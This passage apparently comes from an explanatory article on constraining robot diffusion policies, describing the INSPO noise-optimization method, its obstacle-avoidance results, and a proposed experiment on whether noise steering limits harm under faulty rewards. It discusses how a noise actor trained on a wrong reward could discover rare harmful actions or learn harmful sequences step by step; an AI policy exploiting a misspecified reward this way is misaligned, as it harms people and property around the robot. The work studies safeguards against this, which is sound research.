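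INSPO trains no noise actor. At each control step, the computer searches for a noise vector $w$ that minimizes

$$J(w) = \sum_j \max\big(\lambda_j\, c_j(s, f(o, w)),\, 0\big) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{d} - 1\right)^2.$$

Each $c_j$ is positive if the predicted movement breaks a constraint, for example by passing through an obstacle. The last term keeps the noise near its typical norm. The search starts from 8 to 32 noise vectors and improves them by gradient descent. The robot uses the vector that has changed least from its starting point, out of those whose next movements satisfy every constraint. The gradient must pass through the base policy, so Chen and colleagues use policies that turn noise into actions in a single step.

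Three tests of INSPO used constraints that were absent from the demonstrations. In a version of the T-shaped block task, the robot had to avoid two obstacles. In the Can task, it had to keep the can upright and avoid a moving obstacle. The third test used a one-step VLA on ten LIBERO tasks, again with a moving obstacle. The results below are for policies that work from camera images, with 32 noise vectors. The best possible score is 100, and an episode that breaks a constraint scores 0.

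| Task | Episodes with a violation, ordinary noise | Episodes with a violation, INSPO | Score, ordinary noise | Score, INSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block | 84% | 0% | 12.6 | 67.4 |
| Can | 94% | 2% | 6 | 88 |
| LIBERO, obstacle visible | 92% | 6% | 8 | 82 |

Chen and colleagues put the moving obstacles in the robot's usual path, so these figures don't measure how often robots collide in normal use. But the base policies showed no general tendency to avoid obstacles. The ordinary π0.5 broke the constraint in 96 percent of episodes when the obstacle was missing from its camera images and in 86 percent when it was visible.

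Safe actions were available but uncommon. Generating 32 actions from random noise and taking the safest still led to violations in 78 percent of episodes with the block and 96 percent with the can. INSPO found safe actions because optimizing the noise is a good way to find uncommon ones. A noise actor with a wrong reward is just as good at finding uncommon actions that are harmful.

A real Franka arm had to lift a block past an obstacle. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with INSPO and 2 of 10 with ordinary noise, and every failure was a collision. If INSPO made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 2 percent of the time.

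With INSPO, the planned movement may be safe and the real one unsafe, because the controller doesn't follow the plan exactly. If the base policy can't produce a safe action, the robot needs some other fail-safe, such as stopping. The method also protects only against dangers that someone has specified and the robot can locate. Chen and colleagues didn't combine it with a learned reward, so nobody knows how well the constraints would restrain a noise actor trained to score highly on one.

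### An experiment that would isolate the effect

No published experiment seems to isolate how much protection the frozen weights provide. The two versions of the drawer experiment differ in too many ways to compare directly, since one trains a whole denoising network and the other chooses among 24 noise sequences. Lee and colleagues didn't compare DSRL with retraining under the same faulty rewards, and Simsir and Oguz used correct rewards.

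A direct test could use one base policy in simulation and reward it for a specific harm as well as for success. The harm should come in several forms:

- one that the base policy already causes in about 10 percent of episodes;
- one that it causes about once in 1,000 episodes;
- one that requires a long series of ordinary actions, like pushing the mug off the table;
- one that requires a single action far outside the demonstrations.

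Each form of wrong reward would need training runs using noise steering with and without a noise bound, and retraining with and without a KL penalty. Each method would also need control runs with the correct reward, to measure how much harm it causes by accident. The simulator would count harm separately from the reward.

Researchers should compare methods at equal true success, because a method that learns slowly causes little harm after a fixed number of steps whether or not the constraint protects against a wrong reward. They should also compare a wrong reward given only at the end of an episode with one given for each small step. An actor is very unlikely to discover a sequence with a probability of $10^{-50}$ by chance, but if it is rewarded for every nudge of the mug, it could learn the sequence one decision at a time.

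The test would be large but feasible in simulation. Luo and colleagues used five training runs per reward and 512 test episodes per policy, and found a difference of 9.2 percentage points in wrong-drawer failures, with a margin of 3.8 points. Measuring a harm that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would take several thousand test episodes per policy.
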